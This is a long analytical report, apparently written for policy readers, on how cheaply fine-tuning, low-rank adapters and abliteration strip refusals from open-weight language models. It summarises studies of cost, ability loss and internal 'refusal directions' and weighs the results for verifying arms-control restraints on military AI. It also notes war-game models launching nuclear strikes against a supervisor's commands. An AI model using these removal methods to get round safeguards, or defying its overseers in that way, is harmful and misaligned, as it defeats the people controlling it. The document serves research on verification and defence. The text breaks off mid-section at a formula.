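# Cheap Removal of Safety Training by Fine-Tuning, and What It Means for Verifying Restraints on a State's AI

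## Safety training, model weights and the inspection problem

In safety training, a developer teaches an AI model to refuse some requests. A chat model that will write a cover letter but won't help with a poison has usually had this training. Since 2023, researchers have shown repeatedly that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can undo much of its safety training with a small amount of further training. This first raised concerns about models that companies publish for download, but it also matters for arms control. If a government promises that its military AI will refuse to help with aggression, and an inspector confirms that it does refuse, the value of that confirmation depends on how easily the government can change the model afterwards.

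### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the file of weights and the hardware to run it has, for practical purposes, the model.

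Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, and the model learns to predict how text continues. For a leading system this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no consistent tendency to refuse requests. The second stage, post-training, takes much less computing but a great deal of human labour. Developers show the model examples of good answers, and reward or penalise its outputs according to what people prefer. Safety training is part of this stage, and some of the examples pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal.

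A refusal is therefore an output like any other, in which the model says it will not help. Other unhelpful outputs resemble it. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refusals on grounds of safety or policy from deflections, where the model changes the subject or stays vague, and from answers in which the model says it doesn't know. It treats blank responses separately because they probably come from a filter running outside the model, which an operator can change or remove far more easily than the model's own behaviour. An inspector who counted all four together would be combining outputs that differ greatly in how hard they are to remove.

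### Inability and restraint

A restraint, in the sense that matters here, is a trained disposition not to do something the model is able to do. A model that fails to help plan an attack may have such a disposition, or it may lack the ability, which is not a restraint.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's willingness to give dangerous help separately from its ability to do so. The willingness test puts open-ended dangerous questions to the model and records how often it complies. The ability test uses multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge, and takes the model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to the four options. It can therefore detect knowledge even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal. Multiplying the two scores gives a rough estimate of how much dangerous help a user could get. For example, a hypothetical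 model that scores 70 percent on ability and complies with 5 percent of requests would have an estimate of 0.035. If compliance rose to 90 percent, the estimate would rise to 0.63, even though the model had learned nothing new about weapons.

A restraint on aggression will normally have to leave the model's abilities intact. A state wants its military model to reason well about logistics, air defence and the movement of ships, and a model that can plan the defence of a strait can also plan its seizure. Removing that ability would remove the reason for having the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) raises the same difficulty about computer security, where attack and defence draw on closely related skills, and leaves open whether a developer can withhold one and keep the other. A treaty would therefore have to require a model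 that does not help with aggression even though it could. That disposition lies in the same weights as everything else the model does, and some studies trace much of it to a rather narrow internal signal.

### Changing a finished model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to make a general model better at tasks such as legal drafting, and also to teach it to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing is the same kind of operation with different examples.

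Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way, the low-rank adapter. Much of a model consists of matrices, rectangular tables of weights that multiply the signals passing through. The method leaves such a matrix W exactly as it is and adds to it the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. Training adjusts only B and A, so the count of trained numbers falls from d × k to r × (d + k). For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8:

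- all of W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- the adapter: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers

That is one trained number for every 256. These sizes are ordinary; *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical dimension. But BA can alter what the matrix does only along eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change of this sort, and on the ordinary language tasks they tried, adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. With GPT-3, using rank 4 and putting adapters on only some of the matrices shrank the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

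The adapter is also easy to add and remove. After training, an operator can add BA to W to obtain a single matrix of the usual size, which runs at the usual speed, and can later subtract BA to recover the old W. This makes it easy for a company to switch one model between tasks. A state under inspection could use the same property to keep the certified weights on disk and store the difference between them and the altered weights in a small file alongside.

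An activation edit needs no further training. As a model handles a request, each layer passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. Anyone who has the weights can alter the activations while the model runs, or change the weights once to get the same effect every time. One such edit, commonly called abliteration, removes the signal that carries refusal. Dombrowski and colleagues note that it takes less computing than fine-tuning.

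### The inspector leaves

Suppose two states agree that their military AI must refuse to help plan an unlawful attack. *Treaty-Following AI* develops a similar idea in detail, proposing AI agents that carry out a government's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Building the restraint into the AI is attractive because the parties would then need less intrusive monitoring of how each government uses it.

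Suppose an inspector gives one state's model a large number of test requests and finds that it helps with the lawful ones and refuses the aggressive ones. The inspector issues a certificate recording that this model showed this restraint on this date. After the inspector leaves, the state still has the weights, the chips the model runs on, the engineers who trained it and the data they used.

Earlier arms control treaties covered weapons that were easier to inspect than AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Trained experts can check physical measurements like these independently.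 Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI, and think no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

They criticize the quality of the test, but the problem with certificates would remain even if the test were perfect. Changing a missile after it has been measured means rebuilding it, which takes a workshop and may be visible to a satellite, whereas an operator can change a model by loading a different file. Inspection therefore gives only short-term certainty about software, unless something ties the certified weights to the ones in service.

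Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. By that definition, a single visit is a weak mechanism, because it detects a violation only if the violation exists on the day. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges a version of this problem when it notes that, even if the parties publish the instructions and treaty text that govern their agents, each must still verify that the other's agents are, and remain, deployed with them. The proposal also depends on further research into more durable controls on model behaviour. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, draws on treaty history and similarly concludes that past inspection regimes will be insufficient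 for AI.

A certificate still gives good reason to believe that the restraint is in place, but only for a limited time after the inspection. How long depends partly on the state's motives, which no laboratory can measure, and partly on how much work it takes to remove a restraint. Laboratories have measured that work many times.

### What a customer, a downloader and a state can do

Those measurements come from people with less access than a state has, and the amount of access makes a large difference.

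A company's customer has the least access. Some companies offer API-tunable models: the customer submits training examples through an online interface, and the company runs the fine-tuning on its own machines and keeps the weights, so the customer cannot edit activations. The company can screen the examples, put filters around the resulting model, close the account or withdraw a model altogether. Casper and colleagues cite the GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed in 2025 after outside evaluators found the model excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. Even so, several studies they cite elicited harmful behaviour by fine-tuning models through such interfaces.

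A person who downloads an open-weight model can use every technique described above and leave out the filters. Nobody monitors the use or can recall the copies. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more than three million times a month. Hardware and skill limit what downloaders can do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Developers also tend to publish the weights without the training data or code.

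A state that has built its own model has the code, the data and, unless it has destroyed it, the base model from before safety training. With the base model, it can repeat the post-training and leave out the restraint, rather than remove the restraint from the finished model. This costs more than fine-tuning but doesn't depend on how firmly the restraint was fixed.

A state that buys from a company is in a middle position, which depends largely on the contract. Developers already adjust refusals for such customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that refuse less when they handle classified information. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to have lower refusal boundaries for legitimate security work. Both cases show that a supplier can set a model's refusal level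 to suit the buyer, though neither involves dropping a restraint on aggression. A state might also steal weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

Experiments on open-weight models therefore give something like a lower bound on what a state can do. If a small research group can remove a downloaded model's refusals, a defence ministry with the same model can too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine it under malicious fine-tuning, because people can tamper with it after release. The same reasoning applies to a model that an inspector leaves in a state's hands. Casper and colleagues go further and hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so that defences can only make the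 job harder. An expense that stops a hobbyist may be negligible in a military budget.

### Chat refusals and military orders

Most of the experiments measure something narrower than what an inspector needs to know. Researchers count how many harmful requests a chat model refuses before and after they modify it. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the commonly used lists of requests lean towards ordinary crime, and they wrote 1,111 questions of their own about biological, chemical and computer attacks. But these are still requests from an anonymous user, so they don't show how a model would respond to a commander's order to prepare an invasion.

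Existing tests with military content do not fill the gap. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, found that existing safety tests do not cover the rules that govern military operations, and wrote 519 multiple-choice questions from US doctrine on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. The models' average scores ran from about 81 to 95 percent. Picking the lawful option in a quiz shows that a model knows the rule, which is an ability, but not whether it would decline an order to break it. FitzGerald and colleagues, who build military models at the company EdgeRunner AI, knew of no earlier test set for refusals of military queries. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions for them, and general-purpose models refused between 26 and 98 percent. These were legitimate questions that a soldier might ask, and the company's declared aim is to bring refusals to zero. Both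 groups count a refusal as a fault, which is reasonable when a soldier needs an answer, but a test for a treaty on aggression would have to count refusal as a success.

War games are a closer test of restraint in a state's AI. In one set of simulations that Fujimoto and Benz review, five off-the-shelf models played national decision-makers. All of them showed some escalation, and most also chose violent or nuclear action on rare occasions. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Nobody had removed these models' safety training. Refusing harmful requests in chat evidently does not ensure restraint in a simulated war, so an inspector might struggle to find a model that deserved the certificate even before anyone fine-tuned it.

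Applying the results of the removal experiments to a military restraint is therefore an inference. It is a fairly good one, because both the refusals and the restraint would come from post-training and would be stored in weights that the operator can retrain, and fine-tuning works the same way whatever the examples are about. The inference could fail if engineers who expected tampering managed to train a treaty restraint much more deeply than companies train refusals into a consumer product.

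## Fine-tuning experiments on open-weight models

Nearly all the experiments on removing safety training follow the same plan. The researchers download a model and count how many requests it refuses from a fixed list of harmful ones. They fine-tune it on examples of compliance and count again. Then they test both versions on ordinary knowledge and reasoning to check whether the fine-tuning has damaged the model's other abilities. Papers give a model's size in parameters, or weights, so Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion. They give computing time in hours on a GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that trains and runs these models.

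### Early results

Three groups published such experiments in October 2023. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, each with 7 or 13 billion weights, on 100 examples, using at most an hour of GPU time. They tested each model on 200 harmful requests from categories absent from the training examples. The original models gave harmful answers to between 0 and 25.5 percent of the requests, and the fine-tuned models to between 98 and 99.5 percent. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make Llama 2 safe, but 50 were enough to make the 13-billion-weight version give harmful answers 93 percent of the time. Fine-tuning hardly changed the models' abilities. No model's average score on six standard tests fell by more than a point, and one rose by 2.6 points.

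The change also carried over to other languages, though the examples were all in English. When Yang and colleagues translated the requests into Chinese and French, the two altered models they tried gave harmful answers to between 88 and 98.5 percent of them. If refusals of military requests behave in the same way, an operator might be able to remove a restraint on planning an invasion without using any examples about invasion.

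Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned a much larger model by training only an adapter. Their total budget for generating the examples and renting one GPU was under 200 dollars. The original model refused 744 (95 percent) of the 783 harmful questions they compiled, and the altered model refused 5. A person read all the altered model's answers to check the automatic count. Scores on two general tests each rose by a point. The removal was a little less complete on copyright, which the training examples didn't cover. The altered model still refused roughly a dozen of 103 copyright questions.

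They also compared fine-tuning with a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model is less likely to refuse it. With a simple jailbreak, the original Llama 2 models refused between 35 and 55 percent of requests on another list. The fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, given the same jailbreak, refused none. An inspector who tries many clever prompts and gets refusals therefore learns how the model responds to such prompts, but little about how it would respond after someone retrained it.

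According to Lermen and colleagues, a third group, Qi and colleagues, used a tiny dataset to undo safety training, both on Llama 2 7B and through a company's interface. By the same account, Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken refusal.

By the following summer, removing safety training took minutes. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) used a standard adapter method on Meta's next generation of models, Llama 3. The version with 8 billion weights took five minutes on one GPU and cost less than 50 cents, and the version with 70 billion took 45 minutes and cost less than 2.50 dollars. Newer methods cut the time to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. The result is an adapter of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model. Volkov estimates that pre-training an earlier Meta model with 65 billion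 weights took more than 100 years of GPU time, which is about two million times as long as the 30-minute run.

The loss of ability was minimal on most tests, as Volkov says, but with the standard method the 8-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 76 to 68 percent, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 92 to 87. These were shortened versions of the tests, so some of the difference may be noise. Volkov also describes a fall in the computing time needed to remove safety training, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. But the 2022 figure is scaled up from a project that taught a small model to follow instructions, not one that removed safety training. The evidence for the fall from 2023 to 2024 is better.

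### Larger models and stronger safety training

One might object that these results come from fairly weak models with fairly early safety training. Two studies from 2025 are relevant to this objection. One tested models of different sizes, and the other started with a developer's newest safety methods.

Dombrowski and colleagues used 51 harmful examples to fine-tune away the refusals of five Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, and of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion. They estimated how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its ability by its compliance. The original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, except for the 70-billion model, which complied more often. After fine-tuning, models complied with up to 95 percent. Fine-tuning did not significantly change what the models knew about biology. The larger models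 already knew more, with multiple-choice scores ranging from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama to about 85 percent for the largest.

The safety gap, which is the difference in the estimate before and after removal, therefore widens with size. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95 percent of requests, their estimates would be about 0.52 and 0.81. This probably understates the difference, because each question has four options and random guessing would score 25 percent. The standard correction for guessing puts the smallest model's score at about 40 percent and the largest model's at about 80 percent. A large model's refusals block access to more knowledge than a small model's do, and they were not harder to remove.

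In the same experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues found a loss of performance that multiple-choice tests miss. When they asked harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the written answers, the fine-tuned models scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals. The loss was smaller in larger models, and abliteration caused almost none. Such a loss would matter to an operator who needs a competent military planner, though planning ability may not fall by the same amount as trivia scores. The experiments covered only two families of models, and Dombrowski and colleagues caution that neither had safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning.

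They also found little public evidence that developers tested their own open-weight models with the refusals removed. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had done this before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion weights and had been through the company's latest safety training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the tendencies that score well, and they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

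Wallace and colleagues do not report how many examples this step used or what it cost. They mention a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but they assumed that budget for an adversary carrying out the whole exercise, which went on to train the model in biology and computer hacking. The biology results show that refusals can hide much of a model's ability. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the full course of training, it scored above the experts' baseline of 20 percent. Some of that gain was new skill, but they attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and the use of a web browser.

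OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed tests of a version whose refusals OpenAI staff had removed, and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold in biology, chemistry and hacking. OpenAI went ahead with the release, basing its case on the model's limited capabilities. A state that wants a highly capable military model cannot make the same argument.

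*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results to earlier work. It compares ordinary chat models with their reasoning counterparts, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Both methods it tests, a form of fine-tuning and a form of abliteration, produced models that fulfil harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

### TamperBench

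Each of these studies chose its own models, examples and tests, so if a model had kept its refusals, a reader could not have told whether the model was robust or the attempt to remove them was weak. To address this, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each.

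The researchers tried nine attacks on each model. Two imitate an accident by fine-tuning the model on harmless data, one changing all its weights and the other using an adapter. Six use harmful examples in various forms, including some in other languages and some that combine fine-tuning with the wording tricks of a jailbreak. The last disturbs the model's internal signals as it runs, without changing its weights. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging result. This is a much fairer test of a safeguard than a single attempt, since a real attacker who fails can try again.

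Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A score of 0.74 therefore does not mean that a model complied with 74 percent of requests. Because a badly damaged model can still score high on StrongREJECT, they counted a result only if the model kept at least nine tenths of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that began at 45 percent, for example, could fall no lower than 40.5. Without this limit, the search for the most harmful settings cut one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent, and a model in that state probably could not help anyone do much harm.

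Within the limit, all 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights, excluding those with special defences, reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The attacks don't account for all of this, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone altered it and so had fairly little restraint to lose. The most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models was a version of fine-tuning that uses a jailbreak, which averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with an adapter, so an attacker who knew only this ordinary method would have done nearly as well.

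Hossain and colleagues tested both base models and models that had been through post-training, and found that the effect of post-training differed by model family. In the Qwen family, the post-trained models were somewhat more resistant to attack. At 4 billion weights, the average score under malicious attack was 0.76, against 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama family, the post-trained models scored higher than the base models, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied. An inspector therefore could not infer how durable a model's restraints are just from knowing that its developer had done more post-training.

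The 21 models are small by present standards, so Hossain and colleagues ran a shorter test on two larger ones, using 64 harmful examples and an adapter. Qwen3-32B reached a score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families. They found no sign that size protects a model, but they describe these runs as preliminary and tried only one attack on the Llama model and two on the Qwen model.

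According to Forkast, a trade news site, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as the largest model that Dombrowski and colleagues altered. Its weights have been public since 27 July 2026, as a download of about 1.56 terabytes. Forkast expects that a little fine-tuning would remove its restraints too, but bases this on the earlier research, not on a test of the model. The expectation is reasonable, given that none of the models in that research, which ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion weights, kept its restraints. Kimi K3 would require more hardware, because it does not fit in the memory of the eight-GPU machine that Dombrowski and colleagues used. Even their own largest model could be altered on that machine only in a compressed form. But a state that runs a model as large as Kimi K3 already has the hardware.

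Most of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tried also failed. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The best of them, hardened by a method called TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 below the ordinary model's. But it had lost most of its ability before any attack began, scoring 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published methods themselves, to three models. On the two that had been through post-training, four of the methods left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' abilities and still left averages of 0.70 or more. TAR lowered one model's average from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. With careful tuning, one method held off a deliberately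 weak attack, in which only 2 percent of the data was harmful, but a state has no reason to limit itself to a weak attack on its own model.

### Harmless training data

A state will keep training its military model after the inspector leaves, for reasons unrelated to aggression. It may want the model to know about a new radar or to write reports in a new format. Qi and colleagues observed that training on harmless data can weaken refusal, so this routine training could weaken the model's restraints even if the state doesn't intend it to. There is now better evidence on how large the effect is.

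In TamperBench, the two attacks that used harmless data raised harmfulness with little loss of ability. Their average harmfulness score on Llama 3 8B was 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. Ordinary retraining therefore weakens a restraint but usually doesn't remove it. However, someone can choose harmless data specifically to remove it. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) exploited the fact that most refusals begin with the same few phrases. They constructed 1,000 harmless examples to break the link between those phrases and the refusal that normally follows. This consistently and substantially lowered the safety scores of the 16 models they tested. They suggest that current safety training may depend heavily on memorised sequences of words and less on reasoning about harm.

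A certificate can lapse without anyone intending it, so an inspector who returned to find the restraint weakened would not have proof of a violation. The state could say that it had only been updating the model, and this might be true. A treaty that banned training on aggressive material and let inspectors read the training data could still be evaded, because examples that all look unobjectionable can also weaken the restraint. Inspectors would learn more by testing the model again after each round of training.

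### What removal costs

The table puts the main results together. Where a study counts compliance, the refusal figure is 100 percent minus compliance.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Examples | Time | Cost | Refusals before and after | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 13 billion (Llama 2) | 100 | up to 1 GPU-hour | not given | 100% to 0.5% | 0.7 points, average of six tests |
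| Lermen and colleagues | 70 billion (Llama 2) | about 5,000, by Volkov's account | not given | under $200, including data | 95% to 0.6% | none on two tests |
| Volkov | 8 billion (Llama 3) | two sets, about 5,000 and 18,000 | 5 minutes (fastest method: 1) | under $0.50 | 96% to 4%, chemical and biological requests | 8 points in mathematics, under 1 in general knowledge |
| Volkov | 70 billion (Llama 3) | same two sets | 45 minutes (fastest method: 30) | under $2.50 | 93% to 4%, same requests | 5 points in mathematics, none in general knowledge |
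| Dombrowski and colleagues | 1 to 405 billion (Llama 3) | 51 | not given | not given | mostly over 95%, to as low as 5% | 10 to 30 points in written answers, little in multiple choice |
| Wallace and colleagues | about 120 billion (gpt-oss) | not given | not given | not given | after: near 0% | none reported on GPQA |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion (21 models) | varied | not given | not given | harm score after: above 0.74 in every model | at most a tenth of the MMLU-Pro mark |
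| Hossain and colleagues | 32 and 70 billion | 64 | not given | not given | harm score after: 0.86 and 0.93 | not given |

The rows cannot be used to rank the models, because the studies used different lists of requests and counted results differently. Yang and colleagues checked doubtful cases by hand, because an altered model sometimes begins with a refusal and then answers anyway. Lermen and colleagues searched for stock phrases of refusal and added a human reader for one of their lists. Volkov used a classifier that counts any attempt at a harmful answer, whether or not the answer is any good. Yang and colleagues have more direct evidence of answer quality, since their human raters judged 94 percent of one altered model's answers to be very or extremely harmful.

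Volkov's prices cover only GPU rental, while the 200 dollars reported by Lermen and colleagues includes generating the examples. Neither figure includes the researchers' time or the failed runs that usually come before a successful one. These omissions would probably add little to a government's costs. Forty runs, the number TamperBench uses for each attack, would cost about 100 dollars at Volkov's price for the 70-billion-parameter model. Wages would cost more, but the state already employs the engineers.

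A successful removal proves that safety training can be removed from that model, and its cost is an upper bound, since somebody else may find a cheaper way. A failure would prove much less, because a better attempt might succeed. This is why the consistency of the results matters so much. They come from academic groups, a small research organisation and the developer of one of the models, over three years and with several kinds of safety training. A model whose refusals survived a determined attempt to remove them without heavy damage to its abilities would be important for arms control, but none of these studies found one.

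### Short answers and long tasks

Most of the figures in the table come from single exchanges, in which a researcher asks one question and scores one answer. A model that helps to prepare a military operation, however, may work for hours through intelligence reports, supply tables and maps, using other software along the way, and no single step need look like a harmful request. A restraint on aggression would have to work throughout such a task. The model might stop halfway through, when the plan's aim became clear, or it might object and continue. Fine-tuning on short answers could remove all or only part of that tendency.

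Yang and colleagues ran a small test of whether the removal of safety training carries over to longer conversations, using models fine-tuned only on single exchanges. Two annotators took 30 questions to which an altered model had given a harmful first answer and continued the conversation. The second answer was also harmful in 28 of the 30. The rate fell slightly but stayed high through the third and fourth exchanges, and the annotators stopped there because the models could not take in any more text. This is some evidence that the removal does carry over, though four exchanges are far fewer than a campaign plan would require.

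The OpenAI study comes closer in form, because Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on hacking challenges and simulated computer networks, where it had to carry out a sequence of steps with real tools. But gpt-oss never refused in these tests even before they altered it, so there was no restraint for the fine-tuning to remove. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed the failures in the hacking challenges mostly to general faults such as poor use of time and giving up too early on a promising approach. These results measure how well one generation of models can do long tasks, not how willing the models are to do them.

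Better tests of long tasks now exist, at least for hacking. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has run Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Researchers could build a military exercise of similar length, with an unlawful objective that becomes clear only gradually, and run a model through it before and after fine-tuning. If the restraint lasted better there than in chat, a state would probably need examples from long tasks to remove it. These are more expensive to produce than 51 questions and answers, but a defence ministry could take them from the records of its own exercises.

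The experiments were designed to remove refusals wholesale, and they succeeded even on subjects and languages that the training examples didn't cover. But a state might want to remove only some refusals. A military that wanted help with an invasion, for example, might still want the model to refuse to tell a conscript how to poison other soldiers. The ease with which the effect spreads suggests that removing one refusal while keeping the others could be harder than removing them all. Measuring how much harder would require a different experiment, which counted how many of the refusals a state meant to keep were still there after fine-tuning.

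## Studies of where refusal sits inside a model

The fine-tuning experiments show that a little training removes a model's refusals, but not why so little is enough. Other researchers have looked for the reason in models' internal signals and weights, and they disagree. The cause matters to an inspector because better training might produce a restraint worth certifying if the weakness comes only from how companies now train refusals, but probably wouldn't if it comes from how models learn anything at all.

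### A single direction

A model's activations at each layer form a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. An arrow on a flat map has an eastward part and a northward part, and erasing the northward part of every arrow would remove all information about north and south but keep everything about east and west. In the model's space, a direction can stand for something about the text, such as its language or mood, and erasing that direction leaves thousands of others unchanged.

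Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that was linked to refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but when the researchers erased this direction, most of the refusals disappeared and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, one of Google's Gemma models declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results show that the direction helps cause refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

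Abliteration is the practical use of this edit. Arditi and colleagues show that making the edit to the activations is mathematically equivalent to making it to the weights, and they estimate that the computing for a model with 70 billion weights costs less than five dollars. Fine-tuning costs about the same, but the edit needs no examples of harmful answers.

On a second list, of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 percent. The edited Llama 2 models complied with 4 to 23 percent when each conversation opened with Meta's standard written instructions, which include safety guidelines, and with 61 to 80 percent without those instructions. A state running its own model can leave the instructions out, so the higher figures are the relevant ones.

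The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, the largest edited model in each family scored within 1.5 points of the original. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. Some of the test's questions deal with conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse, so the edit may have affected these answers directly.

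The same signal may explain why some jailbreaks work. Arditi and colleagues found that a string of odd text that made the smallest Qwen model comply also strongly suppressed its refusal direction. They examined only one such string in one model.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" presents its results as proof that such directions exist, but says the finding may not extend to larger models. It also leaves open what the directions represent, since a signal that produces refusal might stand for "harm" or "danger". The question of size is still unresolved. Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, in which each word passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, and none of the studies of internal signals described here tested a very large one. The sub-networks still add their results to a shared list of numbers, so a refusal direction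 could exist there too, though many more weights would write to it. Fine-tuning does work on at least one mixture of experts, gpt-oss-120b, whose refusals OpenAI's researchers reduced to nearly zero.

### Different kinds of refusal

Later work found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, any of which can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

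Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. Some kinds concern safety, such as refusing to help with a crime, while others occur because a question is incomplete or the user wants something the model can't do. In the Gemma model, the directions for different kinds were typically between 53 and 66 degrees apart, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any one of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal.

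Erasing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests but still refused about 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. When Joad and colleagues erased a direction that combined all 11 kinds of refusal, every kind became less frequent.

The narrower edit would suit a military operator, who gains nothing from a planner that guesses when essential facts are missing. Removing only some safety refusals looks harder, because refusals about crime and hate speech disappeared together. These studies did not test whether refusing to plan an attack has its own direction. If it does, a state could remove that restraint alone. If it shares the general safety direction, abliteration would probably remove the model's other safety refusals too.

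### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Qi's 2023 fine-tuning experiments, argues that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama 2 7B opened 96 percent of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The researchers then gave base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal. Depending on the phrase, harmful answers fell from 69 percent to between 2 and 16 percent for a Llama base model, and from 85 percent to between 1 and 14 percent for a Gemma base model. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that text beginning as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training could get good results by teaching little more than the opening.

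To see whether it does, they went through harmful answers one position at a time and compared the next-word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) )

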